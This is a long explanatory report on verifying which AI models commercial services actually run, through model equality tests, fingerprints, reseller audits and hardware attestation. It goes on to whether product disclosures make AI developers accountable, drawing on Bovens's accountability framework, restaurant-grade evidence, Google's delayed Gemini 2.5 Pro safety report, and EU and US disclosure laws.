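Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a practical audit of AI services. Most answers are long texts that never repeat exactly, so there are no As to count. Their test compares two answers position by position and counts the matches. It then compares the average number of matches within each set of answers with the average between the sets:

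distance = matches within the trusted set + matches within the service's set − 2 × matches between the sets

If two answers from the same source match in 12 places on average, and two answers from different sources do too, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If answers from different sources match in only 9 places on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. The team then shuffled the answers, or drew new ones from the trusted copy, to see how large a distance chance would produce.

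The researchers tried the test on models they had deliberately altered, asking each one to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught quantization or watermarking about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%). It was much worse at telling 16-bit models from 32-bit ones. It always caught a swap for a different model, except between close relatives in the Llama family, where it caught about 75% of swaps.

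In summer 2024, the team tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's version of one model) from nine companies that served Llama models. Eleven failed because their answers differed from those of Meta's published weights. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions, so ordinary 16-bit serving can't explain the failures. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one's answers differed from the real Llama 3 8B's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would affect the answers. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

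Percy Liang, who also helped start the transparency index, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies. Together's endpoints passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose Liang's connection to the company and state that no provider saw the results before publication. They also released their code and data.

### False alarms and missed swaps

Some of the 11 failures may have come from honest providers that had added text to the prompt. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only the system prompt of five small models, and Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a different model in 10 of 15 trials. Adding a single space was enough to cause this error for three of the five models.

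Providers often make such changes. Wang and colleagues checked 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosting companies, and found that 44% departed from the model's official prompt format. Some added hidden system prompts.

Their own test checks which tool a model picks when several would do equally well, such as three calendar programs. It gave one false alarm in 15 and told apart all 630 pairs of different models. But a provider could still pass it by cheating only some of the time. A service that answered half its requests with GPT-4o and half with the cheaper GPT-4o mini passed.

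Model Equality Testing is even easier to beat in this way. Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance when only 20% of answers came from a quantized version of the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that occasional substitution makes economic sense for a dishonest provider, because it saves money while most customers get the real model.

An honest change in settings can also look like a model swap. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a test flagged 78% of model swaps and only 8% of small temperature changes, but also 61% of changes in reasoning effort. Anthropic changed the reasoning effort in Claude Code in March 2026 without changing the model.

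### Fingerprints

A fingerprint can instead show which known model a service most resembles. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Models mostly agree, but each has unusual answers that it tends to repeat, such as "petrichor" where most give "lavender". Forty such answers identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by guessing.

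In October 2026, Parikh used this method on 96 OpenRouter endpoints whose providers claimed to serve 13 open models, at a total cost of $7.20. Of these, 92 matched the claimed model. A two-sample test on the same endpoints flagged 22 as different from other providers' versions, but 18 of those still resembled the claimed model more than any other. Many failures in two-sample tests seem to come from differences in how providers serve a model.

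One of the four mismatches was almost certainly a substitution. An endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave answers that matched 90 other models better than they matched Maverick. Two of its answers identified it as Gemma 4, a Google model. It also billed three test messages at 20, 43 and 24 tokens, exactly what Gemma 4 would use, while Maverick would use 15, 40 and 21. On the day of the audit, OpenRouter apparently sent this endpoint four of ten requests for Maverick that didn't specify a provider. The provider insisted that it was serving Meta's official release but did not explain the token counts. Within a week of Parikh reporting the problem, the endpoint disappeared from OpenRouter.

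The other three are less clear. One was probably Kimi K2.5 with its reasoning turned off, though the older Kimi K2 would have given the same answers. Two remain unexplained, and one of them is Mistral's own API, so a mismatch doesn't always involve a middleman.

The token counts were convincing because they agreed with the other evidence. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026), token counts alone identified only half of the related model pairs in the final test.

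Fingerprints can also suggest which model a company built its own from. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, collected one-word answers from 165 models and found that those from Writer's Palmyra X5 were as close to those from Alibaba's Qwen3 235B as two samples from a single model typically are. Parikh found the same pairing. Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own and has not named a base model for it, though it has named one for the model's successor. The resemblance doesn't prove that Palmyra X5 came from Qwen. A one-line question to Palmyra X5 is also billed as 243 input tokens, so hidden text may be shaping its answers.

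Further training can also hide a model's origin. Bruckner found that an Nvidia model, which Nvidia documents as a version of Llama 3.3, looked more like Qwen than like any Llama model. Fingerprinting might therefore have failed to show that Cursor's Composer 2 was built on Kimi.

### Resold access

The worst results come from services that resell closed models without saying how they get them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

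In late 2025, the team compared 24 endpoints from three of the services with the official APIs. Eleven failed a fingerprint test. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On endpoints the team set up itself, the test wrongly flagged 3% of those running the advertised model and missed 5% of those running a different one. A 3% false-positive rate would account for about one of the 11 failures.

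In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial resellers with 275 answers per model. Their classifier labelled 97% of answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5. For the resellers, the share ranged from 13% to 97%. One reseller charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied.

These failure rates are far higher than Parikh's 4 in 96. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the methods and models differ, but the markets differ too. OpenRouter tells customers which company handles a request, while the sellers Zhang and colleagues studied hide their sources.

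A test that confirms a model's identity can miss poor performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services that Zhang and colleagues audited, but it scored about 37% on a medical exam through those services, compared with 84% through Google's own API. The team suspects that the services had cut the model's reasoning to save money.

### Closed models and finished products

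An official API is a good reference for testing whether a reseller runs the model it claims to, but it can't help someone who doubts the developer's own claims. Nobody outside OpenAI has a trusted copy of o3, for example. A tester could compare o3 in ChatGPT with o3 in the API, but OpenAI runs both, so a match would show only that the two are consistent.

Testing whether a service has changed is easier than identifying its model, because the tester can compare new answers with ones the service gave earlier. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that does this continuously and publishes the results. Such a monitor can alert customers to a change the company hasn't announced, but it can't identify the cause.

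Finished products are harder to test than APIs because they add prompts, tools and sometimes a router. In Parikh's tests, a one-sentence system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points, and products often add much more text. Testers of consumer services usually can't change the settings either. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that they typically see only a fixed interface. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), which tries to identify the models inside coding assistants, warns that evidence about a model's family doesn't establish its version, or which model handled a particular request.

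A provider can also change the service the day after a test, or recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Testers can make their questions harder to recognise by writing new ones and mixing them with ordinary requests.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation is a way to check which model a product runs without guessing from its answers. The provider runs the model in a protected area of a chip, called a "trusted execution environment", which even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the chip then signs a report on the software it has loaded, using a key that can be traced to the manufacturer.

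The report covers the model only if it includes a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the system computes this hash at startup, and each signed statement then links an answer to the model, the input and the system prompt. The customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the expected one. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a similar check for safety tests.

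Protection seems to slow a model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced output by 2.9%, from 971 to 943 tokens a second. With a single request, it reduced output by 15.4%, but commercial services usually handle many requests at once. The reduction might be larger for a large model spread over many chips.

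The customer still has to trust several parties. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) lists the chip maker and whoever verifies the reports. It also says that many deployments don't include the model in what the chip measures. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) notes that basic attestation covers the software on a device but not what the device then computes. The signed statement therefore needs to cover each answer as well.

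For a closed model, someone also has to vouch for the hash. If the evaluators who tested o3 before release had recorded its hash, customers could later have checked that they were getting the same file. But codex-1, the version of o3 inside Codex, would have had a different hash, and comparing the two hashes would not have shown that the models were related. The check also wouldn't cover a filter or router outside the protected area.

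The bigger obstacle is that developers don't offer attestation. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents it for their models. Google and Amazon sell the underlying technology but don't provide attestation for answers from Vertex AI or Bedrock. *Beyond Training* estimates that providers could offer it within two or three years if a regulator required it.

### Which disclosures can a tester check?

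Testing works best on claims about a single service, and most of the index's questions about products aren't of that kind.

| Disclosure | What an outsider's test can show | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Open model behind an API | Whether answers fit the claimed model | Occasional swaps; the cause of small differences |
| Closed model behind a reseller's API | Whether answers fit the official API | Whether the official API itself runs the stated model |
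| Model behind a consumer product | Sometimes a likely family | Usually the exact version and the routing |
| Numerical precision | Sometimes that answers differ from the full-precision model | Whether precision is the reason |
| System prompt | Sometimes its length, from billed tokens | Whether the published wording is complete |
| List of products using a model | Sometimes a likely omission | Whether the list is complete, and its ranking |
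| Users, customers and contracts | Nothing | Everything |

The evidence in the quantization row is weaker than it may look. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell four models from their lower-precision versions, and the classifiers were right about half the time, the same as guessing. Attestation would detect these versions much more reliably, because lowering the precision changes the model file and therefore its hash.

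Better tests won't help with the last row, because Ward, the invented hospital program, would answer a tester's questions the same way whether 4,000 or 400,000 nurses used it. Someone has to see the company's logs, invoices or contracts to check a user figure or a customer list.

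## What must be added to disclosure before it is accountability?

Logs and invoices would let an outsider check a developer's figures, but accountability also requires someone who can act on the result. Suppose an auditor had shown in 2025 that OpenAI's list of products running on o3 left out Codex. Under the index's rules, OpenAI could have lost one point out of 100, and nobody could have made it explain the omission.

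### Bovens's definition

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrow enough to test, unlike the looser sense in which people often call an organisation accountable because it is open, fair or well run. Bovens had European Union bodies in mind, but the definition works for companies too.

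The *actor* can be hard to identify. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", where so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders can't work out whom to blame. With a public agency, a forum can deal with this by holding the whole agency responsible or by starting with the person at the top. But an AI product may involve three companies with no common boss. If a tutoring app gives a pupil dangerous advice, the app's maker can blame the model, the developer can blame the app's system prompt, and the cloud provider can blame both. A list of the developer's five biggest external products might at least tell the pupil's parents which developer to ask.

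The *forum* is a specific person or body, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. Transparency alone is not accountability, because an account given to the world at large has no forum. A product list on a website, for example, has no forum until a specific person or body takes on the job of examining it.

The *duty to explain and justify* can be informal or even self-imposed, as when an agency orders a voluntary audit, but the actor must feel bound to give an account rather than free to offer whatever version it likes. Justifying also takes more than stating facts. If Fennick, the invented developer, listed Ward, its program for hospital nurses, readers would learn that Ward exists. To justify Ward, Fennick would have to explain why it thought its model was good enough to help decide which patient a nurse sees first.

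*Questioning* lets the forum challenge an incomplete answer. If a developer lists its top five products, the obvious follow-up questions are how it ranked them, which product came sixth, and whether the list includes products that run on modified versions of the model. Asking OpenAI about modified versions would probably have settled whether Codex belonged on its list.

*Judgement* means that the forum decides whether the conduct was acceptable. It might find, for example, that the developer should have tested Ward before selling it to hospitals. That matters more to patients than a finding that the developer's list is complete, which concerns only the paperwork.

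*Consequences* range from fines and prison to a ruined reputation, and Bovens also allows for rewards. They only have to be possible, and they can come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman may have no power to punish an agency but can expose its failings and leave parliament to act. Bovens argues that without any possible consequence, the actor is merely providing information.

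*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) summarises a distinction Jonathan Fox also made in 2007 between "soft" accountability, where an organisation has to answer for its actions, and "hard" accountability, where someone can also punish it or demand compensation. Fox and Bovens are fairly close in practice, because Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence. But if a company had to answer questions in private and nobody could punish or embarrass it, Fox would call that soft accountability, while Bovens would not call it accountability. Fox's terms are useful for discussing AI companies because they name a halfway position. But even soft accountability involves a duty to answer, and developers reply to the index team by choice.

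### Who can question a developer?

Several groups might read a developer's product list, and their powers differ a great deal.

| Reader | Must the developer answer? | What a bad or missing answer can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Index team | No | A point, and perhaps some bad publicity |
| Large business customer | If the contract requires it | A sale, or a claim for breach of contract |
| Individual user | Rarely | One subscription |
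| Journalist | No | Embarrassment |
| Lawmaker | Usually only to a committee with the power to summon witnesses | A public hearing, and perhaps a new law |
| Regulator | Where a law gives it that power | An order or a fine |

The index team already does much of what Bovens asks of a forum. It questions companies, argues with them and publishes a judgement of what they disclose, though not of how they behave. But companies have no duty to take part, and in 2025 most of those it contacted did not write a report. The team also can't demand internal records and has little power to penalise companies. OpenAI lost one point for leaving the question about external products blank, as did Anthropic, which explained its refusal to answer.

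Wan and colleagues hope the index will also help policymakers, journalists, customers and investors press for change, as they don't expect it to do everything itself. They report that the first edition contributed to the EU AI Act's transparency rules and to a bill in the US Congress, which may well matter more to companies than any score. The team resembles Bovens's ombudsman in relying on others to press for change, but an ombudsman usually has a legal right to see the files.

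Large customers have more leverage. A hospital group negotiating to buy Ward could refuse to sign until Fennick named the model version, supplied test results and promised to report faults. The nurses who use Ward have no such contract, and the patients may not know Ward exists. A journalist can question Fennick on their behalf, and repeat the questions in public, but the company can decline to comment. Only a body with legal powers can require an answer and check it against the company's records.

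### From more disclosure to more accountability

Some people assume that the more companies disclose, the more accountable they become. Written out in full, the argument needs at least five premises:

1. The company discloses the facts that matter, and they are true.
2. People who could act on those facts see and understand them.
3. Those people have something effective they can do.
4. The company notices what they do, and minds.
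5. The company then changes its conduct in a way that reduces the harm.

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) describe a similar chain, which they call an "action cycle". They studied eighteen policies that make organisations publish specific facts, from nutrition labels to reports on toxic pollution. They found that even when people respond to new information, the policy may not achieve its aim. For example, shoppers who read the labels on cookies might switch to a brand with less sugar but more saturated fat, which would not protect their hearts.

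Companies can weaken the first premise without lying. American factories that had to report toxic emissions sometimes changed their estimation methods, and reported pollution fell suddenly even though actual pollution may not have. A developer that ranked its products by users one year and by revenue the next could cause similar confusion. Ananny and Crawford add that an organisation can hide an important fact among many trivial ones. Google has a page of over 600 customer stories, and reading them all would not reveal the company's five biggest external products, though the page may not be meant to hide anything.

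The second premise often fails because information reaches people at the wrong moment. Fung and colleagues argue that people rarely seek out facts and mostly use those that fit into decisions they are already making. They contrast a fuel-economy sticker on a new car, which a buyer can hardly miss, with technical pollution reports that few home buyers will read. An index report is much closer to the pollution report. Someone choosing a translation app is unlikely to open it, and even if they do, the app may by then run on another model. Ananny and Crawford similarly argue that even a full view of software that keeps changing is only a snapshot.

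The third premise depends on people having real choices. American employers must label hazardous chemicals, but Fung and colleagues found that the labels had little impact, partly because workers find it daunting to change jobs or persuade managers to buy different chemicals. A nurse who learned something worrying about Ward would be in much the same position. Ananny and Crawford object more generally that transparency shifts the work of oversight onto individuals, who are supposed to find the information, interpret it and decide what to do, usually alone.

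The fourth premise is that exposure harms a company. It often does, but Ananny and Crawford point to data brokers, companies that trade in personal information and have so far withstood calls for openness. The developer of a popular chatbot may also be able to ignore much criticism, especially if its competitors are no more open.

As for the fifth, companies may improve only what they have to report. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, *Science*, 2013) warns that hospitals required to disclose some aspects of patient safety may let others get worse, or discourage high-risk patients from coming. If Fennick had to report faults in its five biggest products, it would have a reason to move its best engineers from Ward to those five.

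None of this makes disclosure useless, and Fung and colleagues are not against it. They think it works best when six conditions hold:

- A lack of information contributes substantially to the problem.
- People agree on how to measure it.
- The facts are simple enough to communicate.
- Users are willing and able to make better choices.
- The organisation is able to improve.
- It is acceptable for some people to end up better protected than others.

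A product list does reasonably well on the first condition and on simplicity. It does less well on measurement, because ranking products by users, queries or revenue can produce different top fives. The most difficult condition for AI products is unequal protection. The US Congress banned leaded petrol, rather than requiring warning labels and letting drivers choose, because lead can damage children's brains and some neighbourhoods would have stayed more exposed than others. Unequal results may be fine for a meeting note-taker, but for a program that ranks patients, a minimum standard would probably be better than a label.

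Fung and colleagues also argue that disclosure policies don't work without enforcement. A US factory that fails to report its emissions faces a fine of $25,000 per violation, but nobody systematically audits the figures, so nobody knows how accurate they are. American trade unions also had to file financial reports, but for years the Labor Department checked only a few and imposed modest penalties. Many unions filed late or left out information.

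### Disclosure as a first step

Defenders of disclosure can reply that they never expected it to be enough on its own. A court or regulator can't act on what it doesn't know, so disclosure has to come first. Zúñiga (2018) finds that transparency is in some cases a precondition of accountability in *Does more transparency improve accountability?*, a review for development agencies working against corruption. Bovens also calls open government a very important prerequisite. Outsiders could spot the gap in OpenAI's list only because OpenAI had announced elsewhere which model Codex used.

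Disclosure can also change conduct before anyone acts on it. Weil and colleagues report that some chemical companies cut their toxic pollution before the public or the press had responded to the figures. Bovens gives the example of schools in Britain and the Netherlands, whose inspection reports are online. Few parents seem to act on the reports, yet head teachers increasingly feel obliged to account for themselves in public. A developer that had to list Ward might test it more carefully just because it expected questions.

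This is a good reply, but it supports a weaker claim than the original argument, because it shows that disclosure can help a forum, not that a forum exists. A forum also doesn't always need *public* disclosure. METR learned how uncertain Anthropic was about its research speed-up by reading private documents, and a developer intercepted Cursor's traffic and found its Chinese base model. Publication matters most when no one has the right to demand the facts privately, which is roughly the situation with most AI products. It also lets the public check whether the forum is doing its job.

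### The evidence from restaurant grades

Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Researchers on disclosure have long treated these grades as a model. Disclosure should be at least as likely to change conduct here as anywhere else, because the grades are simple, customers see them at the door, and there is usually another restaurant nearby.

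In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie found that after Los Angeles began grading restaurants on hygiene, inspection scores rose and customers became more sensitive to differences in hygiene. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and estimated that the grades reduced hospitalisations for foodborne illnesses by 20%. They also concluded that customers moving to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain the improvement, so restaurants themselves had probably become safer. Fung and colleagues cited the early results as a clear sign that the policy worked.

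Sixteen years later, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the health result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more hospital data and new records of illnesses that doctors must report. The 20% fall did not hold up. A huge salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before grading began, so illness was likely to fall afterwards whatever restaurants did.

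The choice of comparison makes a large difference. To use invented numbers, suppose that hospitalisations start at 100 in each area and fall to 70 in Los Angeles, 90 in Northern California and 71 in the counties around Los Angeles. The fall in Los Angeles is then 20 larger than in Northern California, but only 1 larger than in the neighbouring counties, which had the same outbreak and no new grades.

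In the working-paper version, Ho and colleagues report that illness dropped sharply across Southern California in 1998. When they ran the original test on counties that had not changed their grading, it found the same apparent effect. They also object that the 2003 analysis left out the most common foodborne germ after salmonella. A few outbreaks cause the vast majority of hospitalisations, so over a short period one bad outbreak can easily look like the result of a policy.

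In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their conclusion that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. But they acknowledge that the difference is pronounced only against central and Northern California, and statistically insignificant against the rest of Southern California. Grading might also have affected the neighbouring counties, for example if restaurant chains cleaned up all their kitchens at once, and that would hide a real benefit. Still, the critics' argument is stronger, since the nearby counties share the outbreak and are the natural comparison. But the critics have not shown that grades do nothing for health, because their own improved tests are too weak to detect even a substantial effect.

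The evidence that customers respond to disclosure is stronger. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study run with the review site Yelp and the City of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert for the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one, so some had apparently improved.

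AI product disclosures have few of these advantages. A public inspector visits the restaurant and awards the grade, whereas a developer writes its own product list. Fung and colleagues note that the Los Angeles grades would not work without those inspections. The restaurant must also display its grade, good or bad. The grade measures cleanliness, while the index measures openness, as if Los Angeles graded restaurants on how much they published about their kitchens. If the health benefits of restaurant grades are still in doubt after two decades of research, no one should assume that a list of five products makes AI safer.

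### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), published in *Fortune*, describes Google's repeated public promises to provide such reports. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish a report on safety tests, limitations and effects on society for every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. That October, it agreed to a G7 code of conduct with a similar promise. In Seoul in May 2024, it again promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in assessing the risks.

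On April 2, a Google spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published it. The spokesperson also did not say whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had tested the model, although Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that the company called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It described the model as a preview and said that a fuller technical report would come with the final version. This defence has some merit, because the promises, as *Fortune* describes them, set no deadline. But a safety report is most useful before people start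 relying on the model, and members of the public were already using the preview, while Google was making the model widely available to American college students.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the card "meager". It lacked, for instance, results from attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous answers. Bankston suggested that Google either had not finished its safety testing or had decided to hold back the results until the full release. The first would be much more serious. The public could only guess which was true, but a forum with the right to question Google could have found out by asking for the test dates.

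British lawmakers later questioned whether Google had kept its commitments, according to Stanford HAI's account of the 2025 index. Google eventually published the technical report. Because the commitments were voluntary, the lawmakers could criticise the delay but not penalise it. By then, the US administration that had obtained the 2023 promise had left office. The new administration had cancelled its predecessor's executive order on AI and wanted lighter regulation, so it had little reason to hold Google to the promise.

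Publicity may have helped. Google published the model card within about a week of *Fortune*'s first story, but it had already said the card was coming, so the story may have made no difference.

OpenAI also published the system card for Deep Research, its research tool, weeks after launching the product. In April 2025 it decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", while advertising it as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI may have been right that its reasoning models mattered more, but a company that decides which releases its promise covers and when reports are due can put off giving an account indefinitely.

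### Conditions for a product disclosure

To support accountability, a product disclosure should meet these conditions:

- **Coverage.** It includes the products whose failure would do the most harm, even if they have few users.
- **Responsibility.** It states which company controls the model, the instructions and the filters, and names someone who vouches for the answer.
- **Timing.** It is due by the day the public gets the product, previews included, and again when the underlying model changes.
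- **A forum with access.** A specific body has the job of examining it, and can ask follow-up questions and see the records behind it.
- **Judgement.** That body assesses how the company behaved, as well as how much it disclosed, and publishes its reasons.
- **Consequences.** Silence or a false answer costs the company more than an honest one.
- **Reach.** People who use the product, or whom it affects, can find the information when they need it and have somewhere to complain.

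## Which laws compel product disclosures, and what follows if they are false?

Google paid no legal price for its late safety report because its promises were voluntary. Laws in the European Union and the United States now compel AI companies to disclose some things, and punish some false statements. But most of these rules concern models and their risks, and companies send much of the required information to officials or business partners instead of the public. The position in December 2026 is roughly this:

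| Regime | Who must disclose | What it covers about products | Who gets it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model rules | Developers of general-purpose models | Intended uses and methods of distribution | The EU's AI Office, on request; companies that build on the model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, chatbot rules | Companies that provide chatbots or content generators | That the user is dealing with AI, or that AI made the content | Users | The same |
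| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms and search engines | EU user numbers; content moderation | The public | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Intended uses, restrictions, catastrophic risks | The public | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Much the same as in California | The public and the state | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
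| US consumer-protection law | No general duty, but claims must not mislead | Whatever the company chooses to claim | Customers | Varies by state |
| US securities law | Companies that sell shares to the public | Whatever matters to investors | The public | Damages and fines; prison for deliberate fraud |
| Hiroshima framework | Nobody; it is voluntary | How the company manages risk | The public | None |

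### What the EU AI Act asks of developers

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for developers, which the EU AI Act calls providers. A developer must keep a technical file on its model for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must give information about the model to companies that intend to build it into their own products. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. That summary is the only document the article requires developers to publish, and it isn't about products.

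Annex XI to the Act lists the minimum contents of the technical file, and Annex XII lists the minimum information for other companies. Under the European Commission's *Annex XII*, a company like Khan Academy should learn the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, the rules of use, the licence, the limits on inputs and outputs, and something about the training data. This helps a company choose a model for a tutor, but Article 53 does not require that company to tell the developer what it has built, or to tell its pupils whose model they are using.

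Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which comes with a *Model Documentation Form*. The form marks who may see each item. For example, the AI Office can get the model's parameter count to two significant figures, while companies building on the model get only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion.

The form's closest question to one about products is about distribution. The developer lists how its model has reached the EU market, such as through an API, a software suite or an app, and how much access each method gives. Fennick, the invented developer with a program for hospital nurses, could truthfully write "API and subscription apps" without mentioning the nurses. The form has no question about the biggest products, the biggest customers or the number of users.

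Two other items on the form would have helped in cases like those of Cursor and o3, if the people who needed the information had received it. The first requires a developer that built its model from an earlier one to name that model. A company that modifies someone else's model can itself become a provider, with duties limited to the modification, so Cursor would probably have had to name Kimi K2.5 in its file for Composer 2. But programmers who use Cursor, as customers of a finished product, have no right to see the file. The second item is evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash of its weights. Only authorities receive this evidence, although it would clearly be useful to companies building on the model.

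Companies that sign the code are only "encouraged to consider" making their documentation public, according to the *Transparency Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part of the code on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. They must publish contact details for requests. They must normally answer, within 14 days, a follow-up question from a company building on the model, but a journalist or an ordinary user has no such right. The AI Office can ask only for items it strictly needs, and must keep trade secrets confidential.

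A developer doesn't have to keep the technical file or prepare the information for other companies if it releases a model's weights under a free and open-source licence and publishes the architecture and information on usage. This exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. Developers of exempt models must still publish the training summary.

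### What the AI Office can do about a false answer

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office had no power to enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the office can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order a developer to reduce risks and, in serious cases, ask it to withdraw the model. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline probably applies to the models in the 2025 index that developers chose in May 2025, including o3, and few people may still be using those models by 2027.

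Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer risks a fine if it intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a formal request. This rule is much stricter than the index because it covers incomplete answers. OpenAI earned a point on the index for a one-sentence list of products running on o3, but it would have risked a fine by sending the same sentence to the AI Office if the office had asked for every product.

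The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, written from the viewpoint of a lawyer who represents developers. Developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. The office has also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a channel for companies that build on other people's models. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

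It is too early to tell how strictly the office will enforce the Act. It prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", and it is small for the job. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, three civil society groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing and test results. The groups want stronger enforcement, so they have a reason to stress the gaps, but checking developers' claims can be hard. METR needed extensive access to assess just one company's claims about research speed.

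### Products under the AI Act

Until this summer, the AI Office dealt mainly with models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026. The law makes the office the only supervisor of most products that a developer builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT or the Gemini app. Exceptions include uses in critical infrastructure, policing and the courts. National authorities generally still supervise products that other companies build, such as Khanmigo, unless those products form part of a very large platform or search engine.

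The new powers let officials do much of the auditing that outsiders cannot. Under the amended text, officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its records, question its staff and bring in outside auditors. They can also order a company to give them access to its product and explain it. When the office finds that a company has broken the rules, it must publish the decision, with the company's name and any penalty.

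Oddly, the maximum fine for a misleading reply is lower for a product (€7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher) than for a model (€15 million or 3%). The office can also send a "simple request", which a company may decline to answer, but any answer it gives must not mislead.

More importantly, most of the duties these powers would enforce don't apply yet. The omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as toys and medical devices. For now, chatbot providers must make sure users know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious, and providers of content generators must mark their systems' output. Neither rule requires a tutoring app to tell pupils which company developed its AI.

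The high-risk rules should eventually reveal products that the index misses. The Act lists software for emergency patient triage as high-risk, so Ward, Fennick's program for nurses, would probably qualify if emergency departments used it. Providers of most listed systems will have to register them in an EU database that is largely open to the public. Each entry gives the provider and the system's name and purpose. Registration depends on what a product does, however few users it has, so the database is close to a register of sensitive uses. But it doesn't record user numbers, and it covers only high-risk systems.

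### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law about illegal content and other risks on online services, has produced more public numbers about ChatGPT than the AI Act has. The DSA's drafters were thinking of social networks, marketplaces and search engines.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers January to December 2025 and lists five services: ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT that people build and share), a developer forum, and the video generator Sora 1. The accompanying data include counts of complaints about content and of the actions OpenAI took. OpenAI states that it received no orders from EU governments, under the relevant article, to act against illegal content or provide information. In the letter, OpenAI doesn't give user numbers or specify which language model runs in ChatGPT.

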